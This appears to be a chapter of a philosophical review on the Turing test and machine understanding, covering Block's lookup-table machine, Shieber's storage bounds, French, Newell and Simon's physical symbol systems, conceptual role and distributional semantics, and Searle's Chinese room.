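The odds formula given earlier for the evidence reading shows why the answer matters. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test we put the odds that a machine understands at 1 to 1, and that a machine that understands is twice as likely to pass as one that doesn't. A pass then changes the odds to 2 to 1, and the probability that the machine understands rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If a machine that understands is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, the odds become 1.1 to 1 and the probability rises only to 52 per cent, so a pass provides almost no evidence of understanding, however impressive the conversation was.

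Someone who starts with a more sceptical 10 per cent probability that the machine understands would raise it only to 18 per cent after a pass that is twice as likely with understanding as without it. Two people can therefore agree about how informative a game is and still disagree about whether the machine understands.

Repeating the test helps only if the passes are independent. Five independent passes, each twice as likely if the machine understands as if it doesn't, would raise even odds to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. But if a machine without understanding can pass because it has a general trick for sounding human, the same trick will probably work in the next game, and the second pass adds little. Harder or more varied questions give better evidence than more games of the same sort, because they may test something the trick doesn't cover.

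### Dennett on questions that are hard to fake

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 1985 essay that the Turing test, with its unrestricted questions, is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", and he defied anyone to improve on it. He reasoned that answering even a very short question can require an enormous amount of knowledge. He borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" are the group. If we replace "advocated" with "feared", "they" become the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about committees, demonstrations and what makes officials nervous to tell who "they" are. Somebody could prepare a machine for this particular pair of sentences, but an interrogator can invent a new pair in a minute or so, and the machine's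 makers do not know which one she will choose.

Dennett had also tried this on a real program, CYRUS, which was developed at Yale and answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the American Secretary of State. It did rather well on his travels and meetings. But when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could answer neither yes nor no, although it easily answered related questions. Someone who asked only about the usual topics would have greatly overestimated the program.

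Dennett concluded that anything able to win the imitation game could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He called this the quick-probe assumption, meaning that a brief test can stand in for a much longer investigation. The assumption is reasonable if interrogators may ask about anything and know how to use that freedom. It fails when organizers restrict the topics or when interrogators make small talk, as many real ones do. In the odds formula, probing questions make a machine without understanding less likely to pass, whereas small talk leaves it about as likely to pass as a machine that understands.

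Gonçalves notes in *Can machines think?* that Dennett had second thoughts about the Turing test after his involvement with the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition. In 1997 Dennett wrote that the test called for "too much Disney and not enough science" and was too difficult for the real world. The test's severity, which he had praised, was part of the problem, because no serious program of the time had any hope of passing and the contest rewarded showmanship.

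### Block's lookup-table machine

Dennett argues that nothing unintelligent could converse well enough to pass the test in practice, while Block tried to show that something unintelligent could pass in principle. Shieber explains the disagreement by comparing intelligence to a cold and to fluency in Italian. People who reject the test think of intelligence as being like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can fake the symptoms to stay home from school. People who accept the test think of intelligence as being like fluency. If Pietro has talked with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that he is only pretending to be fluent. If understanding is a competence, it looks much like fluency, but if it is an experience, it looks more like a cold.

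Block begins by making the strongest case he can for reading the test as a definition. He removes the human judge, because people are too easily fooled. His example is ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It searched for key words, so a remark about the user's father would bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges may also reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore asks the reader to grant that we can identify sensible replies without relying on anyone's impressions. He then defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because this is a capacity, a paralysed person or a clever person who plays dumb still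 has it.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though vast. A large team of programmers with an enormous grant goes through them all and keeps those in which the second speaker's contributions make sense. To keep the character consistent, they might ask themselves what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. They record all the conversations they keep on tape.

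The machine only searches the tape. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up. In a tidier version, the programmers store one good reply to each thing the interrogator might say, then one to each thing she might say after that, so the list becomes a branching tree.

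This machine responds sensibly whatever the interrogator types, so it meets the definition. Yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the tape.

He denies that the same holds for every machine. People might give a computer ways of learning and solving problems, and then the intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents did a great deal to produce it. This agrees with Turing's defence of the learning machine. Block's comparison is with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, and when we hear how he does it we stop thinking that he is. (Block adds that he had been told the story was true.)

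Turing had anticipated part of this reaction. He remarked that when people are told how a machine could do something clever, they tend to think the method "really rather base" and refuse to be impressed. That is a prejudice if it applies to every method, since any explanation of a mind will describe parts that are not themselves clever. Block's objection to his machine is more specific. Looking up an entry is the same operation whether the tape holds philosophy or gibberish, and the machine does not relate one idea to another while it talks. He writes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing would be just as simple.

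*Psychologism* is Block's word for the conclusion that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One such flaw in its behaviour might be its ignorance of anything that happened after the tape was made. Block had considered an interrogator who asks about the latest events in the Middle East, and he replied that the programmers could choose to imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years. But if the interrogator told Crusoe the news, he could still discuss it the following week, whereas the machine could do so only to the extent that the programmers had foreseen the news.

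### Counting the conversations

The table would be absurdly large. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, because so much of any text is predictable from what precedes it. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a sensible transcript of 1,000 characters, or about 200 words, involves roughly 1,000 such choices. The number of sensible transcripts is then

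2^1000 ≈ 10^301.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole transcript, the universe would be too small by a factor of about 10^221. The branching tree is much smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark. If half of the 1,000 characters are the interrogator's, it needs about 2^500 branches, or 3 × 10^150, which is still far too many to store. For a full hour, Block roughly estimates 10^1500 strings, based on a hundred sentences with 10^15 possibilities each.

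These points do not defend the test as a definition, because a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute a definition. A definition of "triangle" that included some four-sided figures would be wrong even if there were not enough ink in the world to draw them. A proponent might add the condition that the machine must not rely on an astronomically large store. Block answers that this gives up the definition, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the machine.

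The example is a weaker objection to Turing himself if Copeland's reading is right. Copeland reads Turing's claim as being only about what plays the game in the actual world, so a machine that cannot exist there is not a counterexample.

### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing can still show, with a negligible chance of error, that a machine is not the kind Block describes. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by posing random challenges that could all be met only by extraordinary luck if the claim were false.

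Good answers in a test are evidence of a general capacity. Shieber compares this with throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch on it. If 75 out of 100 land on red, the patch almost certainly covers more than half of the board, even though most of the board is untouched. Similarly, suppose a machine responds sensibly to 75 per cent of a random sample of k possible lines of questioning. If its capacity covered less than half of all possible lines, the probability of its doing this well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 samples and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. It is therefore very unlikely that a machine could pass a long test by luck, like a monkey hitting on good replies at a typewriter.

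This argument does not yet rule out the lookup table, which has the general capacity. Shieber addresses this by considering storage. A table that covers every conversation n characters long needs about 2^n entries, so a machine with S bits of storage can hold a complete table only for conversations of up to log₂ S characters. To estimate the largest S that physics permits, he imagines filling the accessible universe with cubes 10^−35 metres on a side, each holding one bit. Packing in more information below that scale would create a black hole. This gives about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. Since log₂ 10^200 is a little under 670, a table as big as the universe would run out after some 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute.

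The conclusion depends little on the exact physical estimate. If the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the critical length would rise only to about 4,000 characters, or 800 words. A newer principle, which limits the information in a region by its surface area, lowers the capacity to about 10^120 bits and the length to about 400 characters. This limit applies however finely matter divides, so it also counts against Block's suggestion that a machine the size of a human head might hold all his tapes if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) accounts for the time signals need to travel across such a store. His *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) summarizes the result, which is that a memorizing machine could pass for a few seconds at most.

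The same arithmetic applies to a language model. A model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A complete table of that size would cover about 44 characters of conversation, which is less than a typical sentence. The model may well have memorized many passages from its training text, but it cannot be holding a long and unpredictable conversation by looking up each reply.

In the odds formula, Block's machine falls under P(pass | not U), the chance that a machine without understanding passes. It is certain to pass, but there is no chance that the machine being tested is of that kind, so it adds nothing to this probability. The example therefore refutes the claim that passing the test defines understanding, but not the claim that passing is evidence of it. A machine that people could build and that passed without understanding anything would weaken that evidence.

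Shieber claims to have answered only Block's argument, not to have excluded all such machines, and says that another argument might succeed. Block himself mentions a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. Shieber's first step also assumes that interrogators sample at random from all possible lines of questioning, which they do not. An interrogator who adapts her questions to the answers may do better than random sampling, but one who stays on familiar ground may do much worse.

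He also argues that an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions, because anyone who knows the questions in advance can write a convincing transcript. Readers of a published conversation with a machine cannot tell whether the questioner kept to subjects that the machine handled well. The transcript is therefore weaker evidence for them than the conversation was for an honest questioner, unless they have good reason to trust how she chose her questions.

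### French on human experience

While Block worries that machines that do not think could pass the test, the cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that machines that do think could fail it. He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Their philosophers decide that an object can fly if observers watching it on radar cannot tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes does fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail. French thought that the imitation game similarly detects only human-like intelligence.

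French's interrogators would look for the associations beneath conscious thought. They might first ask a group of people how suitable "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or of a computer company, and then put the same question to the witnesses. People tend to give similar ratings without looking up an answer, because they have eaten breakfast, seen advertisements and heard thousands of silly and serious words. French concluded that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass such a test.

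The first part of the argument is strong. Shieber considers it uncontroversial that passing the test is not a necessary condition of intelligence, and calls French's treatment of the point "particularly trenchant". Turing himself conceded that an intelligent machine might fail, but said that this need not trouble us if a machine did succeed. Failure is therefore weak evidence that a machine does not understand, particularly if a question about something like the name of a cereal gave it away.

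The second part is a prediction about what it takes to pass, and it assumes that such associations come only from living a human life. But people also leave traces of them in their writing. A network trained on a great deal of human writing might rate "Flugblogs" much as we do without ever having eaten breakfast. A good score would then show that the machine had absorbed the habits of people who had experienced the world, not that it had experienced the world itself.

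### Gonçalves on the thought experiment

All these arguments treat the test as something that could be carried out. If the game is a thought experiment, as Gonçalves believes, they miss what Turing was doing, and the details that would be careless in a laboratory design are part of his argument against particular opponents.

Gonçalves supports this with the events of 1949. Before then, Turing had preferred chess for showing machine intelligence. In the Manchester discussions that autumn, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be completely specified, while Jefferson's lecture had singled out speech as what separates humans from animals. Turing then switched to conversation, the ability his critics had chosen. Gonçalves also finds a source for the human competitor in Jefferson's discussion of the physiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises. Jefferson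 remarked that a real tortoise would soon find one of them "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". The real tortoise would thus expose the impostor, as player B is meant to do in Turing's game. Jefferson attributed such differences in behaviour to sex hormones, and Gonçalves suggests that Turing began with a man imitating a woman partly as an ironic answer to this.

On this account, Turing also has a reason for changing the players. The physicist Ernst Mach described the basic method of thought experiments as varying the conditions, continuously if possible, to see whether our expectations still hold. We see a stone fall from a tower and from a mountain, so we expect it to fall from the distance of the Moon, and then we expect that the Moon itself tends to fall. Turing likewise changes the players one step at a time and asks where the difference in kind is supposed to appear.

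*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) blames Weizenbaum for the usual picture of the test as a contest in fooling people. Turing asked whether a machine could learn enough to converse like a person, whereas Weizenbaum asked how simple a program could be and still seem intelligent. Gonçalves regards the success of language models as a discovery about language, because it shows that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules.

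The historical case is persuasive about why the paper took the shape it did, but less persuasive as a reason to think that Turing had no real experiment in mind. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a giggle, and thought he meant it more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy. But Turing wrote that the only satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". In a 1952 broadcast that Shieber quotes, he also gave advice about running a test, saying that a jury should judge many times and should sometimes be dealing with a real man, so that its members could not simply answer "machine" every time. Gonçalves takes the talk of an experiment to refer to the long project of building a machine that learns, but Turing could have believed in that project and also wanted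 to see the result.

If Gonçalves is right, Block's machine is a fair reply, because Turing's test is also an imaginary case. But experimenters then cannot rely on Turing's authority for any particular procedure. They have to show that a machine would fail their test if it did not understand the questions.

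## The view that manipulating symbols is enough for meaning

Block thought his lookup-table machine unintelligent because it only fetched stored replies. A better machine would take a sentence apart, combine its parts with other stored information and work out what to say. Many people in artificial intelligence and philosophy have held that doing enough of this, in the right way, is enough for a machine to understand its own words. Lovelace came close to the idea when she suggested that the engine might compose music if someone expressed the relations between sounds as operations. Later supporters had working computers to test the view on, and they disagreed about what a symbol must be related to before it means anything.

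### Physical symbol systems

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the view its best-known form in a 1975 prize lecture, which they published the following year as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define symbols as physical patterns that can be parts of a larger structure, called an expression. The symbols might be patterns of charge in a computer's memory, and an expression might be the list (TEA IS HOT), which puts three of them in order. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a changing collection of expressions and has processes for creating, modifying, copying and destroying them. Such a machine could create the new expression (IS TEA HOT) from (TEA IS HOT).

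An expression designates an object if having the expression allows the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. For example, a computer interprets the word PRINT when it meets the word in a program and prints something.

Newell and Simon based their model of designation on list processing, a style of programming they helped invent in 1956. One list could contain the address of another, and a program could follow that address to the second list. They recalled that colleagues kept asking where the data were, finding it strange that there were only symbols leading to other symbols. Logicians and early computer designers had treated symbols as meaningless marks, but Newell and Simon thought designation supplied the physical relation on which meaning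 rests.

According to their hypothesis, physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means" for acting with general intelligence. "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind can be organized to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. By general intelligence they meant behaviour as broad in scope as a person's, suited to the system's ends and adapted to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

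Newell and Simon's hypothesis goes beyond Turing's argument from universality. Turing argued that a universal computer can imitate a brain if someone can calculate what the brain will do, which could be true even if the brain contained nothing like a symbol. Newell and Simon claimed that the brain does contain symbols. They called their hypothesis an empirical generalization, "not a theorem", and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which helps doctors know what sort of cause to look for. As evidence that manipulating symbols is sufficient for intelligence, they cited programs that played chess, solved puzzles and handled some language. To show that it is necessary, they cited psychologists who had recorded people thinking aloud over a problem and then written symbol-manipulating programs to model what those people did. They also counted the lack of a comparably specific rival theory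 as evidence, but neural networks are now a serious rival.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is about intelligent action, and it implies less about meaning than people often suppose. Designation is easy to arrange inside a computer, because engineers build the memory so that an address leads to a list. It is much harder to see how the symbol TEA could designate tea. By Newell and Simon's definition, it does so only if the machine can affect tea or if tea can affect what the machine does, so rearranging expressions would not be enough.

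### Taking care of the syntax

In *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland (1981) explains how rules that don't refer to meaning can still give results that fit it. He starts with formal systems, which are like games defined only by their tokens, starting position and permitted moves. A game of jumping pegs would be the same game if played with helicopters on a big enough board. A computer is an automatic formal system, which makes the moves itself.

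School algebra is a formal system too. One of its rules allows a player to delete a number added to both sides of an equation, so that x + 3 = 5 + 3 becomes x = 5. To apply the rule, a machine only has to check that the two marks after the plus signs have the same shape. But if the marks have their usual meanings and the first equation is true, the second must be true as well. Haugeland calls such a rule truth-preserving, and he writes that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". A machine that starts from true formulas and uses only truth-preserving rules will never produce a false formula, even though it doesn't use their meanings.

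Haugeland also asks what makes an interpretation the right one. Imagine a machine that prints strings such as =5=1÷ and 71÷92×, which are gibberish on the usual reading. The machine uses fifteen marks, and there are more than a trillion ways to assign the fifteen usual meanings to them. Nearly all of these produce more gibberish. In one of them, "=" means one, "5" means plus, "1" means equals and "÷" means two. The first string then reads 1 + 1 = 2, the second reads 9 = 27 ÷ 3, and the machine's other outputs are true as well. Anyone who knows this code can also predict what the machine will print. If it has printed 7401, which reads "9 − 6 =", the next mark will be ×, which means three. Haugeland concludes that this interpretation really connects the marks with numbers.

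But the pattern does not always single out one interpretation. Suppose the machine printed only additions, such as 2 + 3 = 5. They would all remain true if every numeral stood for twice its usual number, since 2 + 3 = 5 would then mean 4 + 6 = 10. Multiplication rules out this doubled reading, because 2 × 3 = 6 would mean 4 × 6 = 12, which is false. As a system gets richer, fewer interpretations fit it, but it doesn't follow that a rich enough system of words about tea would fit only tea.

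Haugeland admitted that truth is only a small part of what matters in conversation. Questions and most jokes are neither true nor false. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "It is Chicago" is false but more sensible than "2 + 7 = 9". To interpret a talking machine, one has to show that its remarks make sense given what was said before, and he knew of no satisfactory account of making sense. He suggested, not very seriously, that the rules might need to preserve "nonasininity". Nobody had such rules, so a conversing machine could not have the guarantee that algebra has.

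He also considered the objection that even a perfect talking robot would be a hollow shell, because its words would have only the meanings we give them, like the words in a book. He replied that a book does nothing with what is written in it, whereas such a robot would defend its opinions and change them in response to contrary evidence, which suggests that the opinions would be its own. He thought critics had a better chance arguing that no such machine would even seem to have ordinary common sense. Language models have made that argument much harder to sustain, so the dispute has returned to whether a machine's words have any meaning of their own.

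### Rapaport and Helen Keller

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport tried to explain how a machine's symbols could have meaning when the machine has only symbols. In *How to Pass a Turing Test*, Rapaport (2000) called his theory syntactic semantics and offered it as a way of understanding how computers can think. The theory starts from an old definition of syntax as the study of relations among the members of one set, such as words, and semantics as the study of relations between two sets, such as words and things.

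If a system contains representations of things as well as words, the relation between the word "tea" and tea has a counterpart inside the system, between the word and the representation of tea. Because the word and the representation belong to a single set, the relation between them is syntactic. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, gives an example from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who proposed that people represent numbers in three ways: as words, as Arabic numerals and as positions on a mental line. The line gives the words and numerals their meaning, but all three representations consist of neurons.

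An obvious objection is that such a system is like a dictionary, which defines every word using other words and is useless to someone who knows none of them. Rapaport answers that the brain is closed in the same way. Everything that reaches it from outside becomes neurons firing, and it has only those firings to work with, yet we still understand things. On his account, we understand one domain by relating it to another we already understand, and the chain ends with one we understand only through the relations among its own parts.

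His main example is Helen Keller, who was born in 1880 and lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. In March 1887 her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand with finger signs. Keller soon learned to spell the names of objects that Sullivan gave her, but she mixed up "mug" and "milk", and she later described this stage as "monkey-like imitation". On 5 April, Sullivan had Keller hold her mug under the spout of a pump and spelled "water" into her free hand as the water ran over the other. Keller at once asked for the names of the pump, the trellis and Sullivan, and according to Sullivan she learned thirty new words in a few hours.

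Rapaport points out that Keller had been linking words with things for weeks and using the words to get what she wanted. He argues that at the pump she gained the idea of a name, which let her sort what was in her mind into words and things and think about the relation between them. He models the change in SNePS, a program that stores beliefs as a network of nodes joined by labelled links. At first "name" is only the label on a link, which the program uses but cannot have beliefs about. When "name" becomes a node, the program can believe that "water" is the name of water.

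This is a good account of how reorganizing what is already inside a system could turn association into language. It is weaker evidence that a system needs nothing from outside, because Keller had cold water running over her hand. Rapaport himself says she needed to understand the water before the word could mean it, and quotes her description of it as "the wonderful cool something that was flowing over my hand". He can correctly reply that her sensation was inside her too, but water touching her hand caused it.

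The philosopher John Searle argued that a person could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. A critic complained that Rapaport meant something different from Searle by "syntax" and "semantics". Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, answered that the critic had misunderstood the theory. But Rapaport counts anything inside the system as syntax, including a memory of cold water, so his claim that syntax is enough is weaker than it seems.

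### Meaning as a place in a network

Conceptual role theories hold that a word gets its meaning from the part that the associated concept plays in a person's reasoning and actions. They work best for logical words. Someone who accepts "tea is hot" and "tea is wet" may infer "tea is hot and tea is wet", and from that sentence she may infer either half. A person who reasons like this plausibly knows what "and" means, even though the word names no object. Scientific terms are another good case. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining any of them separately. Most people can say little about what force ultimately is, yet their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless.

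The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill applied the theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They were answering the claim that a model trained only on text has no meanings because nothing connects its words with objects. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated that claim with an octopus that eavesdrops on human messages. Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference cannot be what determines meaning in general. The word "justice" names no object, and people can think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that couldn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine.

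Even a concrete term such as "postage stamp" covers possibilities that nobody considered when learning it. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The term's meaning therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it shifts when they do. Once credit cards became a way of paying, people knew that they could buy stamps with them.

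On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters has already learned part of what those words mean. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach meaning because human concepts shaped the text. Scientists can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produces those movements, and a learner might similarly work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention a mathematical result that the geometry of a changing system with many dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one varying quantity. This result doesn't show that language models recover human concepts, but it is a reason not to rely on intuition when judging how much a learner can get from text.

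Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. The word "water" meant something before anyone knew water's chemical composition, and the discovery enriched the concept. Piantadosi and Hill expect pictures and other kinds of input to enrich a model's concepts in the same way. They concede that the models of 2022 lacked much of what people have, including knowledge of the goals and desires behind what people say.

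The theory does not support reading the Turing test as a definition. Piantadosi and Hill say that nobody can determine from a model's design, training text or training objective whether it has the right concepts, because that depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Block's lookup-table machine would therefore lack the right concepts however well it talked, since its entries about stamps have no effect on its entries about letters.

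*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the argument even for logical words. It grants that the theory is right about these words and that a model uses "and" according to the rules, but maintains that the model's "and" still means nothing. A lot depends on what the rules connect. If they lead from one thought to another, a model can follow them only if its sentences already express thoughts, which critics deny. Some theorists instead state the rules for strings of words. A model can certainly follow those, but it is easier to doubt that following them is enough for meaning.

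Another objection comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of the theory, on which making inferences is a social practice. Someone who says the tea is hot commits herself to its not being cold, and other people may ask for her reasons and stop trusting her if she has none. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models undertake no such commitments, that people supply all the norms in a conversation with one, and that no improvement in the models' abilities would change this. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the standing it lacks. The argument is persuasive about responsibility but less so about understanding, because a castaway still understands the word "tea" when nobody is left to hold her to what she says. A follower of Brandom could answer that she learned the word among people who held her to what she said.

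### Tea, coffee and hammer

Conceptual role theorists focus on inferences, whereas language models learn from which words appear near each other. Distributional semantics studies meaning through these patterns. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) describes it as one of three approaches, along with formal semantics and grounded semantics. As a small example of what it can do, suppose we count how often the words "drink", "hot" and "nail" appear near "tea", "coffee" and "hammer" in a small collection of texts.

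| | drink | hot | nail |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| coffee | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. We multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

tea and coffee: (8×9 + 6×7 + 0×0) / (√100 × √130) = 114 / 114.02 ≈ 1.00

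tea and hammer: (8×0 + 6×1 + 0×9) / (√100 × √82) = 6 / 90.55 ≈ 0.07

Nobody told the program that tea and coffee are drinks, but their vectors are similar to each other and unlike the vector for hammer. Coffee's higher counts make no difference, because the measure ignores a vector's length. Real systems use far more text and vectors with many more entries, and recover far more. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers aligned word vectors from texts in different languages and translated between the languages without knowing in advance which words matched. That could work only if the patterns in the languages had much the same shape.

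However, the cosine similarity between tea and coffee is the same in either direction, but many inferences hold in only one. If something is tea, it is a drink, though a drink need not be tea. Cosine similarity alone cannot represent this, so it captures much less than a conceptual role. "Hot" and "cold" would also get similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences, even though calling the tea hot rules out calling it cold.

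The counts also don't show which liquid "tea" names. They would fit almost as well if "tea" meant coffee and "coffee" meant tea. Adding columns for "leaves" and "beans" would rule out the swapped reading, much as multiplication ruled out the doubled numbers, but a reader who didn't already know what leaves and beans were would have the same difficulty with the new columns. Kennington asks students what "red" means, and they are always stumped. One usually says that it is a colour and another may mention wavelengths, but a child can pick out red things without knowing about wavelengths. The counts would put "red" close to "blue" but wouldn't help anyone find a red thing.

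Piantadosi and Hill could accept all this, because they think that picking out an object is only part of a word's meaning. A person who had read about tea only in novels would know that people offer it to guests and sometimes let it go cold, and could talk about it sensibly without being able to recognize a cup of it.

### Whether language models are symbol systems

A language model also represents words as vectors, but it learns them by predicting text and recalculates them as the context changes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with SOAR, an influential program that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. Nothing in a language model's design or training explicitly encourages it to form symbols, yet even GPT-3, an early model, could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning.

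A generally intelligent language model would support Newell and Simon's claim of sufficiency in one sense. Language models run on digital computers, which closely resemble their physical symbol systems, so such a model would show that people can organize a system of this kind to be intelligent. But Newell and Simon meant that thinking would consist of manipulating the symbols. Haugeland remarked that one object can be several machines at once, depending on the level of description. At a low level, the computer manipulates numerals by rules that preserve truths about numbers, apart from rounding, but those numerals do not stand for tea. At the level where the output is about tea, nobody wrote the rules, and nobody has proved that they preserve truth or good sense. Training has produced a machine whose output usually makes sense, but without the guarantee that made Haugeland's principle attractive.

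Newell and Simon's claim of necessity predicts that close analysis of an intelligent system will reveal symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report something of the kind in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced the whole process by which a network builds its internal vectors with one equation that builds them from a symbolic structure. For a list, such a structure could record which item comes first and which second. The replacement left behaviour largely unchanged, both in small networks they had trained to manipulate lists and in large language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

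The structures closely approximate what the networks do, and the networks developed them without anyone writing them in. This strongly supports a hypothesis related to Newell and Simon's 1976 one. But Newell and Simon also required that a symbol be free to designate any expression, and that expressions last until something modifies or deletes them. A good approximation to a network's vectors does not show that the network meets either requirement.

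People used to argue that minds must use symbols because minds can combine familiar parts in endless new ways and learn quickly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reviews evidence that modern networks can also combine parts in new ways, and that they do this better and learn faster after meta-learning, or training in how to learn new tasks. If so, these abilities are no longer good evidence that a mind has built-in symbols. They might still be signs that a network has developed its own symbols, and the paper calls for more diagnostic tasks and closer study of the networks' mechanisms.

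*Language and Thought* (2025) places the symbols in the language rather than the network. It argues that the success of language models vindicates neural networks as a design, but also shows the power of natural language, a symbolic system that "makes general inference computationally tractable". The paper acknowledges that others think language contributes much less to thought. Its view fits how models solve hard problems by writing out their working. The written steps stay in the prompt, where the model can return to them, so they resemble Newell and Simon's lasting expressions more than anything in the network's passing calculations does.

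Language models therefore support conceptual role theories more directly than they support the 1976 hypothesis, because they learned from relations among words and nobody gave them symbols and rules for thinking. But Newell and Simon's definition of designation is still a useful standard. van Duijn and colleagues describe systems in which a program called a harness lets a language model run code, browse the web and respond to the results. If such a model can open a file by writing the file's name, the name designates the file in Newell and Simon's sense. The word "tea" would designate a particular cup of tea only if something also connected the model's input or output to that cup.

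## Searle's view that manipulating symbols is never enough

Newell and Simon held that a large enough symbol system, organized in the right way, would be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle replied that no program could be enough by itself, because a person could carry out every step of it and still understand nothing. He made this case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) with a thought experiment now called the Chinese room. It drew so many replies that by 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes was defining cognitive science as a continuing effort to prove Searle wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

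### A person who follows the program

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that he didn't, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle had no objection to weak AI, his term for using such programs as tools for studying the mind. He objected to strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

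Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another by their shapes alone. Searle doesn't know that the batches are a restaurant script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well. But he knows what the English stories are about, while in Chinese he only knows which symbols to write.

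In the Chinese case, Searle acts as the computer. He has everything that a program could give a machine, so if the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a machine understand Chinese. His argument covers every program, including especially crude ones like Block's lookup table, because a person could in principle follow any program by hand. Turing had described something similar in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "paper machine" was a person who played chess by following written instructions and didn't need to know the game.

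Searle accepts that the room is competent, since it answers new questions correctly, but he says it lacks intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, and he says the computer, like his car, understands nothing. In a 2010 summary he said he had also shown that a program isn't sufficient for consciousness. The encyclopedia points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this, because a program might produce understanding without experience.

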